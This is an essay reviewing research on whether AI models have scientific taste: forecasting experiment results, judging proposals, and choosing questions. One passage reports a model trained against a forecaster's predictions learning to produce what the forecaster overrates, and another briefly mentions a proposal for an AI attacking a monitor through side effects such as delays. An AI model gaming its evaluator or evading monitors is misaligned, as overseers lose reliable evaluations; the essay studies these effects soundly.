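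### What current models can predict

Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to predict the effects of 269 ideas for improving solutions to small machine-learning problems. One idea for predicting New York taxi fares was to add each trip's distance from the airports. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions correlated at 0.7 with the actual changes, compared with 0.6 for the better judge in the earlier bell-curve example. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the idea it ranks first should deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea.

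These figures probably overstate the models' ability. To get a wide range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues had AI systems design half of the ideas to look plausible but make the score worse. A judge whose only skill was spotting the ideas meant to fail would have predicted the direction correctly up to about 74% of the time. Every idea on a real laboratory's list is meant to work, so telling the good ones from the bad should be harder.

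Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. A good forecaster should do the same, because pulling uncertain estimates toward the average corrects for the optimizer's curse. With a correlation of 0.7, a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions would rise by about 0.49 for each unit of actual change. Opus 5.5's predictions rose by 0.61, so they were slightly too extreme.

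Past results seem to improve a model's predictions more than extra thought does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 records of earlier experiments from the same project, including failures, and compared its ranking of new experiments with the actual results. Across five projects, the records raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the model had to choose three of 16 experiments, the records reduced the gain it lost by missing the best one by 58% on average.

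In one of those projects, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.89. This fits Sourbut's view that taste comes from observing experiments in a particular field, and is hard to explain if taste depends only on general capability.

Records from other projects helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison. They can also mislead a simple forecasting method that looks up similar past experiments. Variants of Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, had mostly helped in other projects, so the forecasting method predicted that another variant would help a small model called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon.

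This experience is expensive to collect. The full set of 2,653 experiments took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $430,000 at the $2.50 an hour used earlier.

### Ideas that look good on paper

Forecasting matters partly because an idea's appeal is a poor guide to its results. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out an idea that they had received at random. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas on paper, and other reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

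| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, and lower on every measure afterwards. The study clearly shows that the AI ideas' scores fell more, but the final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts as a single data point, so we can't conclude from it that the human ideas were better.

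The fall happened because the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas as a group. It wasn't the winner's curse, since the researchers hadn't picked the ideas with the highest scores. The reviewers' comments suggest that when they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. Once they saw results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

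Some of the AI ideas also included more than was practical. Six of them called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

The scores ideas received before execution were mostly only weakly related to their scores afterward. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting once executed. This is a reason for caution about models trained on opinions, such as citations or journal decisions, instead of experimental results. But the study covers only ideas for prompting language models, and the AI-written ones came from a 2024 system.

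### How many trials a forecast saves

Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas and can test one idea from each pair. If it picks at random, it will test the better idea in about 50 pairs. If it uses a judge that is right 77% of the time, like the systems of Wen and Mule and their colleagues, it will test the better idea in about 77.

To get 77 without a judge, the laboratory could test both ideas in 54 pairs, which always finds the better one, and pick at random in the other 46, which finds 23 more. That takes 154 trials. The judge therefore saves 54 trials out of 154, or 35%. In general, a judge with accuracy *a* saves a share of

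1 − 1/(2*a*)

At the 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas, the saving is 21%.

Real savings seem to be about this size. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built a judge into an AI research agent. At each step the agent drafted 15 versions of its next change, and the judge chose one to run. With the judge, the agent took 14.9 hours to reach the score it usually reached in 24, a saving of 38%. In separate tests with other models, this kind of judge picked the better of two candidates 65 to 69% of the time. For that accuracy the formula gives a saving of 23 to 28%, but there is more to gain from choosing among 15 candidates than between two.

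A second version of the judge ran quick pilot experiments before choosing. In the separate tests, five minutes of piloting raised accuracy to 79%. The pilots used computing time, so the agent took slightly longer, 15.5 hours, to reach its usual score. But its final score was higher, and it achieved about 70% of the improvement it would have made if it could have run every candidate without using any computing time and kept the best.

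### From two ideas to a thousand

Picking the best idea from a long list is harder than picking the better of two. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model picked the better of two solutions 61% of the time, but ranked the best solution first in longer lists only 31% of the time. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a longer list contains more wrong choices.

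The laboratory with 1,000 ideas, 20 useful ones and money for 50 trials shows what such a judge is worth. Suppose that a judge's accuracy is the chance that it scores a useful idea above a useless one, and that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Useful ideas found in 50 trials | Random trials needed to find as many |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50 |
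| 63.6% | 2.4 | about 120 |
| 77% | 5.2 | about 260 |

A judge with 77% accuracy has a hit rate of about 10%, the same as the good judge in the original example. About 45 of its 50 choices fail, but it saves roughly 210 of 260 trials, a much larger share than it saved on pairs.

This calculation is weak because the 77% comes from published work, so most of the losing ideas were good enough to appear in a paper. A laboratory's own list also contains many hopeless ideas. These may be easier to reject, but a model trained on papers has had few examples of them to learn from. The lower score on unpublished ideas suggests that the real task is harder, though 33 pairs are too few to establish that. A company that records all its failed experiments could train or prompt its models with those records instead of papers.

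Training a model on a forecaster's predictions can also make those predictions less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose improvements to language models, and rewarded it according to another model's forecasts instead of real experiments. Early in training, the forecaster ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. As the first model learned to produce whatever the forecaster rated highly, accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. For example, the forecaster wrongly predicted that one change to Nanochat's training would help, and the share of Nanochat proposals that used it rose from 30% to 79%.

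The remedy was to run some of the highest-rated proposals and give the forecaster the results, which kept its accuracy at 61% or above. In one stretch of training, the forecaster scored over 14,000 proposals with only 69 new experiments to correct it. Checking the highest-rated proposals led to much better ideas than checking the same number at random.

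## Whether models can judge research proposals

Running an experiment shows whether a forecast about it was right, but researchers never carry out most proposals. Some tests of whether models can judge proposals therefore rely on the opinions of experienced researchers, while others use later recognition, such as which journal published the work or how many papers cited it.

### Getting researchers to agree

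In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers had never thought to test. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system could attack the monitor more successfully by observing the monitor's side effects, such as delays.

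Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

At first these preferences matched only 53% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. The figure rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Neither step was enough by itself:

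| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion helped only where researchers were confident, perhaps because they learned which of their opinions they could defend. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to do more than cancel random errors. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

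For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and no proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time, though the estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs are removed to meet the ten-pair limit.

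### What the models scored

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model above chance, though narrowly. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%.

Even Fable 5's overall score could be luck. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average, and the standard deviation of the scores would be about 5.2 points. The actual standard deviation was 5.1. Changing the instructions also reshuffled the ranking. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When told to give their own opinion instead, Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, both rose to 62%.

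The detailed results give better evidence that Fable 5 does more than guess. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69%. A model that guessed would score that high less than once in a thousand tries.

Baig and colleagues found that one of the two main reasons for the models' failures was sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed the least consistent model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for Fable 5. The test averages over both orders, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

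The other was fixation on the question. Judges were told that every proposal answered its question well enough, so they should consider only the quality of the idea. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on which one answered it better. Fable 5 scored only 31% on those pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Chatbot training may encourage this habit, since it rewards models for answering the question.

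The models also gave little weight to novelty. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but hardly at all with the models' own. If the novelty ratings follow a bell curve, always picking the proposal rated more novel would match the researchers' choices roughly 65 to 72% of the time, more often than any model did in the main test. So the models may detect much of what the researchers liked without counting it in a proposal's favor.

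### What a low score means when experts disagree

Disagreement between researchers limits how well any judge can score. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and researchers identify it independently and with equal accuracy. Their rate of agreement then determines how accurate they are, and a perfect judge would match their answers exactly that often:

| Agreement between two researchers | Accuracy of each researcher, and score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge who is right 70% of the time |
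|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 55% |
| 68% | 80% | 62% |
| 77% | 87% | 65% |

Without the filtering, a perfect judge would have scored about 62%, and 92 pairs would have been too few to distinguish it from Fable 5. With the filtering, Fable 5's score of 60% implies that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, well below the researchers' 87%.

But the filtering also removed the hard cases. A laboratory with a list of plausible ideas mostly faces choices on which researchers disagree. Researchers' agreement on those choices is close to chance, so the models can't do much worse than they do.

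The 77% isn't quite a fair target for the models either, because the researchers discussed each proposal with a colleague while the models worked alone. One researcher also supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test depends heavily on one person's taste. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% while Fable 5 scores 62%. With only 52 pairs left, that gap could easily be due to chance.

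The way Baig and colleagues chose the proposals may also have made the models look worse. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals, which AI graders and an AI agent cut to three with some human feedback. Before the test began, this screening had removed most of the proposals that a model could recognize as bad. The NIH data on grant reviewers have the same problem.

Some disagreements between researchers about a proposal may have no right answer. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, which an experiment might settle. But in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no experiment can show whose weights are correct.

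Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, studied differences in taste among seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals. A general judge that had seen none of the seven researchers' choices still predicted them with 68.0% accuracy, in a score that gave confident choices more weight. Adapting the judge to each researcher, using 15 of that person's earlier choices, raised accuracy only to 69.3%. Either the researchers shared most of their taste, or 15 choices are too few to learn how they differ.

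A model that disagrees with researchers may have a different taste or no consistent taste. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, try to separate the two. They give a model a research goal and the current results, ask it to choose the next direction, and compare its choice with what the human researchers proposed. They count steady preferences for another direction separately from choices that keep changing. The steady differences mostly persisted when the prompt changed, and different models shared some of them. On *TASTE*, by contrast, the models whose answers changed most with the order of the proposals were closer to having no consistent taste.

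A model can also score low on *TASTE* and still have good experimental taste. At maximum effort, Opus 5 beat the expert baseline on TasteVal, where it could run experiments and learn from them, but it was near chance at guessing which untested proposals researchers would like. Baig and colleagues tested models released up to July 2026, so their results don't include Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, which did best on TasteVal.

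### Learning taste from journals

Models can also be trained to judge research. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* did this with records of which journals published which work. The researchers reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. Judges then had to say which of four tiers of journal each article came from. The results for 120 pitches in management research were:

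| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading AI models, average | 31% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36% |
| The same editors, majority vote | 42% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 41% |
| Best model trained on journal records | 59% |

The best trained model has only 4 billion parameters and learned from 4,479 pitches. Training three models in each of eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Scores for the best model in each field ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

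The 31% understates how well the leading models judge. Many of their errors came from leniency. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in one tier. Three leading models scored between 74% and 79% at picking the better of two pitches, which is the skill a laboratory needs more when choosing what to try. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on journal records scored 84%. It led the best untrained model by about 20 points at naming the correct tier, where that model scored 39%, but by only about 6 points at comparing pitches.

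The comparison with editors also calls for caution. The editors agreed more about which pitches were better than about the boundaries between tiers. The test also marked them wrong whenever they rated an idea highly that had ended up in a minor journal, even if better journals had been wrong to reject it. The trained models, by contrast, had learned from thousands of examples of what the test would count as correct.

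A model can outperform people by learning from decisions that similar people made, because much of the luck in each decision averages out over thousands of them. The model then learns the editors' common standard, along with the errors they share.

The trained models' confidence was also a fairly good indicator of their accuracy. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, they chose the correct tier 95% of the time on average across the eight fields. A laboratory could let such a model decide the pitches it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Extra reasoning didn't help on this task. GPT-5.5 scored 31% with high reasoning effort and 32% with none, and a model trained to reason before answering reached only 40% in management. Perhaps this kind of taste is easier to learn from examples than to work out step by step.

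### Learning taste from citations

Citations are the other common measure, and people used them to assess human taste before applying them to models. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) proposed a citation-based score that rewards researchers for concentrating on important work as well as for publishing a lot.

Raw citation counts favor older papers, so *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the number of citations a paper gains per month. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by their velocity over 15 months, then asked models to rank the same papers from summaries of their ideas. The leading models of late 2025 did badly. Even with the full introduction and methods of each paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated with the velocity ranking at only 0.525.

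That test was hard because every paper already had at least 20 citations and all were about similar methods. It also had no human scores for comparison. Velocity is still higher for ideas that other people can use immediately, so a paper that becomes important ten years later would rank near the bottom.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used a much larger collection of 720,341 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and year, and one had clearly more citations. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one, and training rewarded it when it picked the more cited paper. An answer counted as correct in the tests only if the model gave it in both orders. The largest Qwen3 model improved on citations and also on two yardsticks it hadn't trained on:

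| Yardstick | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first of these without any such training, so a large general model can already predict citations about as well as a specially trained one. But predicting citations is easier than judging proposals, because abstracts usually report results and so often show the model that an idea worked before it rates the idea's importance.

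The researchers then trained a second model to propose ideas. It read a paper and wrote several possible follow-ups. A small version of the trained judge compared every pair, and training rewarded the follow-ups that won most often. Three leading AI models then compared the second model's ideas from before and after training, and preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time. They did so 73.0% of the time when an untrained judge gave the rewards, so most of the improvement didn't require learning from citations.

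Nobody carried out the ideas, which is a serious gap. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI ideas that had looked better than human ones before anyone tried them, the advantage disappeared. Lin and colleagues found that a forecaster became less accurate than guessing when another model trained on its predictions. The idea generator might similarly have learned to write ideas that its judge overrates.

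### Fashion and prestige

A judge trained on journals or citations may learn what is fashionable or prestigious instead of what is good. If papers on a popular topic get more citations, the judge can score well by recognizing the topic. In one published example, the citation judge reasons in a similar way, predicting that a paper on optimization methods will get more citations than one on generating training data, partly because methods for generating data go out of date quickly.

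Prestige seems to be the smaller problem for the citation judge. It never sees authors' names, and training still improved its accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 points on pairs of papers linked to the same professor and on pairs about very similar topics. But a paper can still be fashionable within a narrow topic, and good writing also attracts citations.

For the judges trained on journals, two tests in management help to show how much depends on fashion:

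- A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from 2025 and later, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The older training therefore kept about two thirds of the advantage over random guessing. Changing fashion could explain at most the other third, and some of that may be due to the smaller set of older articles.
- When the researchers cut each pitch to a short statement of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small model had apparently learned mostly from the way authors framed their work, and the large one more from the idea itself.

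Some preferences persist when fashions change, but they could still be prejudices. According to the study, its models may inherit journals' bias against novel work and toward dominant schools of thought.

Defenders can reply that human taste comes from the same signals. A doctoral student learns what good work looks like from the papers that leading journals accept, the talks that people praise and the ideas that a supervisor dismisses. It seems unfair to call the result taste in a student but fashion in a model. Recognition also often follows usefulness, since researchers cite a method partly because it worked for them. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This supports the defenders a little, though the reviewers may share the field's fashions.

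This reply is right about where much of human taste comes from, but researchers also learn by watching their own experiments fail, and papers mostly leave those failures out. A model trained only on papers learns what researchers will value, but it would need the results of actual experiments to learn when those researchers are wrong.

How much this matters depends on how closely recognition tracks value. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with future citations, and citations correlate at 0.5 with the real value of the work. If the scores carry no other information about value, they correlate with it at only 0.35. Under the earlier bell-curve formula, the proposal the judge scores highest among 100 is then worth about 0.9, which is clearly better than a random choice but half of the 1.8 it would be worth if citations measured value perfectly.

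The larger risk comes from every laboratory using the same trained model to judge proposals. Human reviewers disagree so much that an unfashionable idea rejected by one panel has a fair chance with the next. A shared model would reject the same ideas everywhere, so nobody would run the experiments that could show which rejections were mistakes.

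## Whether models can choose good questions

Choosing a question requires thinking of options as well as comparing them, while a judge of proposals only has to compare options that somebody has already written down. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems in TasteVal, and Maier notes that people set the research topics even in the project with 936 AI scientists. A few tests from 2026 do make models supply the question or plan.

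### Predicting a field's next papers

*IdeaTaste* covers four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. AI agents could search only papers published by the end of 2025, and each had 20 steps to read and write one proposal. Six models wrote over 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared them with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026, in two ways:

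- Citations. The score for a proposal and a paper is the number of sources they share divided by the number that either one cites. If each cites 20 sources and 5 are the same, the score is 5/35, or 14%. Each proposal is compared with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so agents can't do well by crowding into one corner of the field.
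- Ideas. One AI model summarizes each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another decides which headings a paper and a proposal agree on. Rarer kinds of agreement count for more. In automated research, a shared approach counts about three times as much as a shared motivation.

A score of 100% isn't a sensible target, because researchers in the same field don't all write the same paper. The researchers therefore also scored the 2026 papers against one another and called the result the human level. The averages across areas are:

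| Measure | 2026 papers against one another | AI proposals against 2026 papers | Share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18.6% | 4.8% | 26% |
| Ideas | 12.3% | 2.2% | 18% |

No group of agents reached half the human level on either measure. The groups in the main comparison had only 300 proposals each, while the areas had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, so a paper had more chances to match another paper than to match a proposal. But scores rose only slightly when the researchers enlarged some groups to the size of the field. Memory of the 2026 papers doesn't seem to have raised scores. The four models released in 2026 might have seen some of those papers in training, yet they matched fewer ideas than the two older models.

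The comparison still favors the humans, because people writing in 2026 could read other work from that year and some were continuing their own projects from 2025. The six models were also mostly small or cheap, so the results may be weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Broad directions and concrete approaches

The researchers conclude that models reach the directions a field pursues but rarely its concrete approaches. Part of the evidence comes from labeling each document in automated research by task and method. The table shows how much of the human activity DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered, with common labels counting for more:

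| What the agents had | Tasks | Methods | Combinations of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned topic | 50% | 75% | 26% |
| An assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals | about 95% | 91% | 50% |

Agents assigned a topic covered nearly all the tasks and methods but often combined them differently from people. They matched hardly any more ideas than agents that were not assigned a topic.

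The agents without a topic are the better test of problem choice, though, and they missed half of the human activity on tasks. They used 36 task labels, while the human papers used 200. Nearly half of their labels were for two tasks, testing AI agents and checking scientific claims. The other group's work was broader because the researchers assigned it topics in proportion to the existing literature. So the model could work in most of the field's directions when given a topic, but it was poor at finding them by itself.

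A comparison by heading also gives the conclusion only partial support. Averaged over areas and set-ups, the share of 2026 papers with a match was:

| Heading | Another 2026 paper | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 36% | 12% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Both models matched far fewer approaches than problems, but so did people. Llama reached about a quarter to a third of the human level in every category. DeepSeek fits the conclusion better, since it fell from 8% of the human level on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on research plans, though 8% is already very low.

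An AI proposal that differs from the published approach isn't necessarily worse. One 2026 paper deals with language models made of many sub-networks, called experts, that don't all fit in a device's fast memory. Its solution is to train the model to reuse the experts that are already loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem would leave the model unchanged and predict from the user's prompt which experts to load. The proposal counts as a miss, although nobody has compared the two methods.

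### Better designs, weaker questions

Hall and Myers tested how well models choose research problems in political economy, where researchers often have to work out cause and effect from events they didn't control. In the test, SnyderBench, 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models proposed studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a design that could credibly answer it. For comparison, Hall and Myers condensed 22 highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and Hall's former advisor. They gave the models summaries of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste.

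AI graders and PhD candidates in American politics then read pairs of proposals, one by a model and one based on a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They chose the design that would answer its question more convincingly. Separately, they chose the proposal that would teach them more about an important question, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

GPT-4 won 9% of its comparisons on design. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the two groups may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, nearly all new models beat Snyder's papers on design. These models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates otherwise similar cases, such as candidates who barely won an election and candidates who barely lost. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*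 (杨, 2026).

The models did much worse on the question itself. 杨 reports that no OpenAI model won more than half of these comparisons and that only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder's papers.

Design may be easier to learn because textbooks explain what makes a design credible. The models also had an advantage in design, since many of Snyder's papers are decades old and standards have risen. The cleanest natural experiments often answer narrow questions, so a model that starts by looking for a clean design may choose a question that few people care about.

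The comparison put the models' questions at a disadvantage, because it set their ordinary attempts against Snyder's most successful papers. Suppose Snyder had written 100 papers, the 22 in the test asked the best questions, and the models' questions were as good as those in all 100. Even with perfect graders, a model would win only 11% of the time, because only 22% of its questions would be in the same range as the tested ones, and half of those would win. The real effect must be smaller, since citations are only a rough guide to the quality of a question. Still, losing somewhat more than half of these comparisons doesn't show that a model chooses worse questions than Snyder usually did.

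There may also have been no clear standard to meet, since the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person thought of it, which would leave AI little chance of winning. But graders can share a mild preference and still agree little more often than chance. If each independently prefers Snyder's question 60% of the time, two graders will agree on only 52% of pairs. Discussion might also have helped, as it did for confident judgments in the AI safety test by Baig and colleagues.

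### Ideas that later appeared in print

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, matched AI ideas with later papers and also took those papers' success into account. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI, using only literature from before June 2023. For half of them, it started from an existing paper and searched for related work. For the other half, it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. Each matching paper received a score of

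0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

where citations are scaled from 0 to 1, and venue is 1 for a leading AI conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if it has none. Another AI model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas from 1 to 10:

| Result | Ideas written after reading | Ideas written from the topic name |
|---|---|---|
| Share matching a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average score from later papers | 0.297 | 0.119 |
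| AI judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| AI judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The AI judge rated the two groups almost equally on overall quality, but their scores from later papers differed 2.5-fold. Among the ideas written after reading, those the judge rated more novel tended to get lower scores from later papers (a correlation of −0.29), and those it rated more feasible tended to get higher ones (0.25). The judge gave 8 out of 10 to an idea for a game-theoretic framework to align groups of AI agents, but the idea matched no later paper. Jiang considers it too broad to make a publishable contribution.

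Jiang infers that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but this score can't show it. An idea that nobody else had gets 0 however good it is, so a negative correlation with novelty is partly built in. Carrying out the ideas, as in the study by Si and colleagues, is a better way to find out whether the judges overrated them.

The score also measures influence less well than the formula suggests. The median score for ideas written after reading was 0.403, almost exactly what a paper gets for appearing at a leading conference with hardly any citations. These ideas matched nine papers each on average, so a match may often mean little more than a shared topic. Llama 3.3's knowledge cutoff was also December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang's example of a successful prediction is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an August 2023 method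 for controlling image generators.

### Whether good taste means agreeing with the field

If a model's idea matches later research, that is some evidence the idea was good, since at least one group of researchers thought it was worth their time and got far enough to write a paper. If a weak model's ideas match no later work, they are more likely to be wrong than to be good ideas that researchers haven't pursued yet.

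The expert review in *IdeaTaste* gives this view modest support. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents without knowing which were AI proposals. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals with a human counterpart scored 54 for expected success, and the others scored 47. Their overall ratings hardly differed, at 39 and 38. The 2026 papers scored 71 for expected success, but that comparison favors the papers because reviewers read the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often says that the method worked.

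Other results from the same study show that matching human ideas can be a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, but such a large gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

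Scoring proposals by matches also rewards predictability. Using the same method as for matching ideas, the researchers found that 10.3% of each 2026 paper in automated research, on average, had already appeared in earlier papers. The human level in that area is 10.5%. Someone who submitted the entire earlier literature as "proposals" would therefore reach 97% of the human level, much more than any model did, without a new idea. The agents had instructions to propose something new, and DeepSeek's proposals overlapped less with earlier work than the human papers did. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that high matching doesn't imply high quality, and uses "taste" only to describe what a community chooses.

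Even a perfect prediction of what the field will do next may be a poor guide to what to work on. Suppose two questions have answers worth 10 each, and other researchers have a 90% chance of answering the first soon but only a 10% chance of answering the second. A laboratory that was certain to answer whichever it chose would add about 1 by working on the first and about 9 by working on the second. A test that rewards matching what the field does next would usually favor the first. This matters more for AI than for one scientist, because thousands of copies of a model could all choose the question that people were about to answer anyway.

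The field's own choices aren't ideal either. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical scientists explored too conservatively to make discoveries quickly. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their own papers. They favored ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Expert ratings may therefore penalize unusual questions, just as matching does.

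Evans also reports that no model proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that something has no effect, unless asked to, while people did so more freely. This is a gap in the models' choice of questions, because null results can save other researchers from wasting trials. But an analysis of 39 million papers found that null claims also became much rarer in published papers after ChatGPT's release. If AI use caused that change, papers from 2026 partly reflect the models' taste, and a model could match them better by also neglecting null hypotheses.

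Measuring what an idea achieves avoids rewarding imitation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind. The best training method devised by an AI achieved 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented. But the test specified which kind of gain counted, so it couldn't show whether a model would have picked a worthwhile goal.

### Why problem choice is hard to score

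The value of a question can take years to become clear. Jiang allowed 30 months for later papers to appear, and by then much stronger models had replaced Llama 3.3. *IdeaTaste* needed only eight months of papers to see what people had chosen to work on, but that was too short a time to see whether they had chosen well.

Telling good choices from lucky ones also takes many projects. Distinguishing a hit rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence requires about 200 completed projects in each group. A researcher who got one clear result every six months would need a century to reach 200. AI systems can propose that many projects in an afternoon, but somebody still has to carry them out, and a project that asks a good question can fail because of poor execution.

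The hardest information to get is what scientists would have found if they had chosen other projects. A project worth 5 was a good choice if the alternatives were worth 2, and a bad one if they included a project worth 50. Publications record only the chosen project, so historical data can't show how often scientists miss better questions, or whether a model would have found them.

Cheap execution could make part of this easier to measure. In fields with inexpensive trials, a laboratory could have experts and a model choose 200 projects each, then give all 400 to the same AI agents without revealing who chose which. At $282 per project, the average cost of a TasteVal run led by the best model, the experiment would cost about $113,000. It could also include some of the ideas that each side rejected, to provide the missing record of how such ideas would have turned out. The laboratory would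 soon know which ideas worked, though judging their importance might still take years.

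## What happens when AI systems carry out research themselves

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, compares the judgment of the company's models with that of its researchers. It uses the company's own logs, which record many research decisions and what happened after each one.

### Choosing the next step

The sessions date from January to March 2026. In each, an Anthropic researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. The test works as follows:

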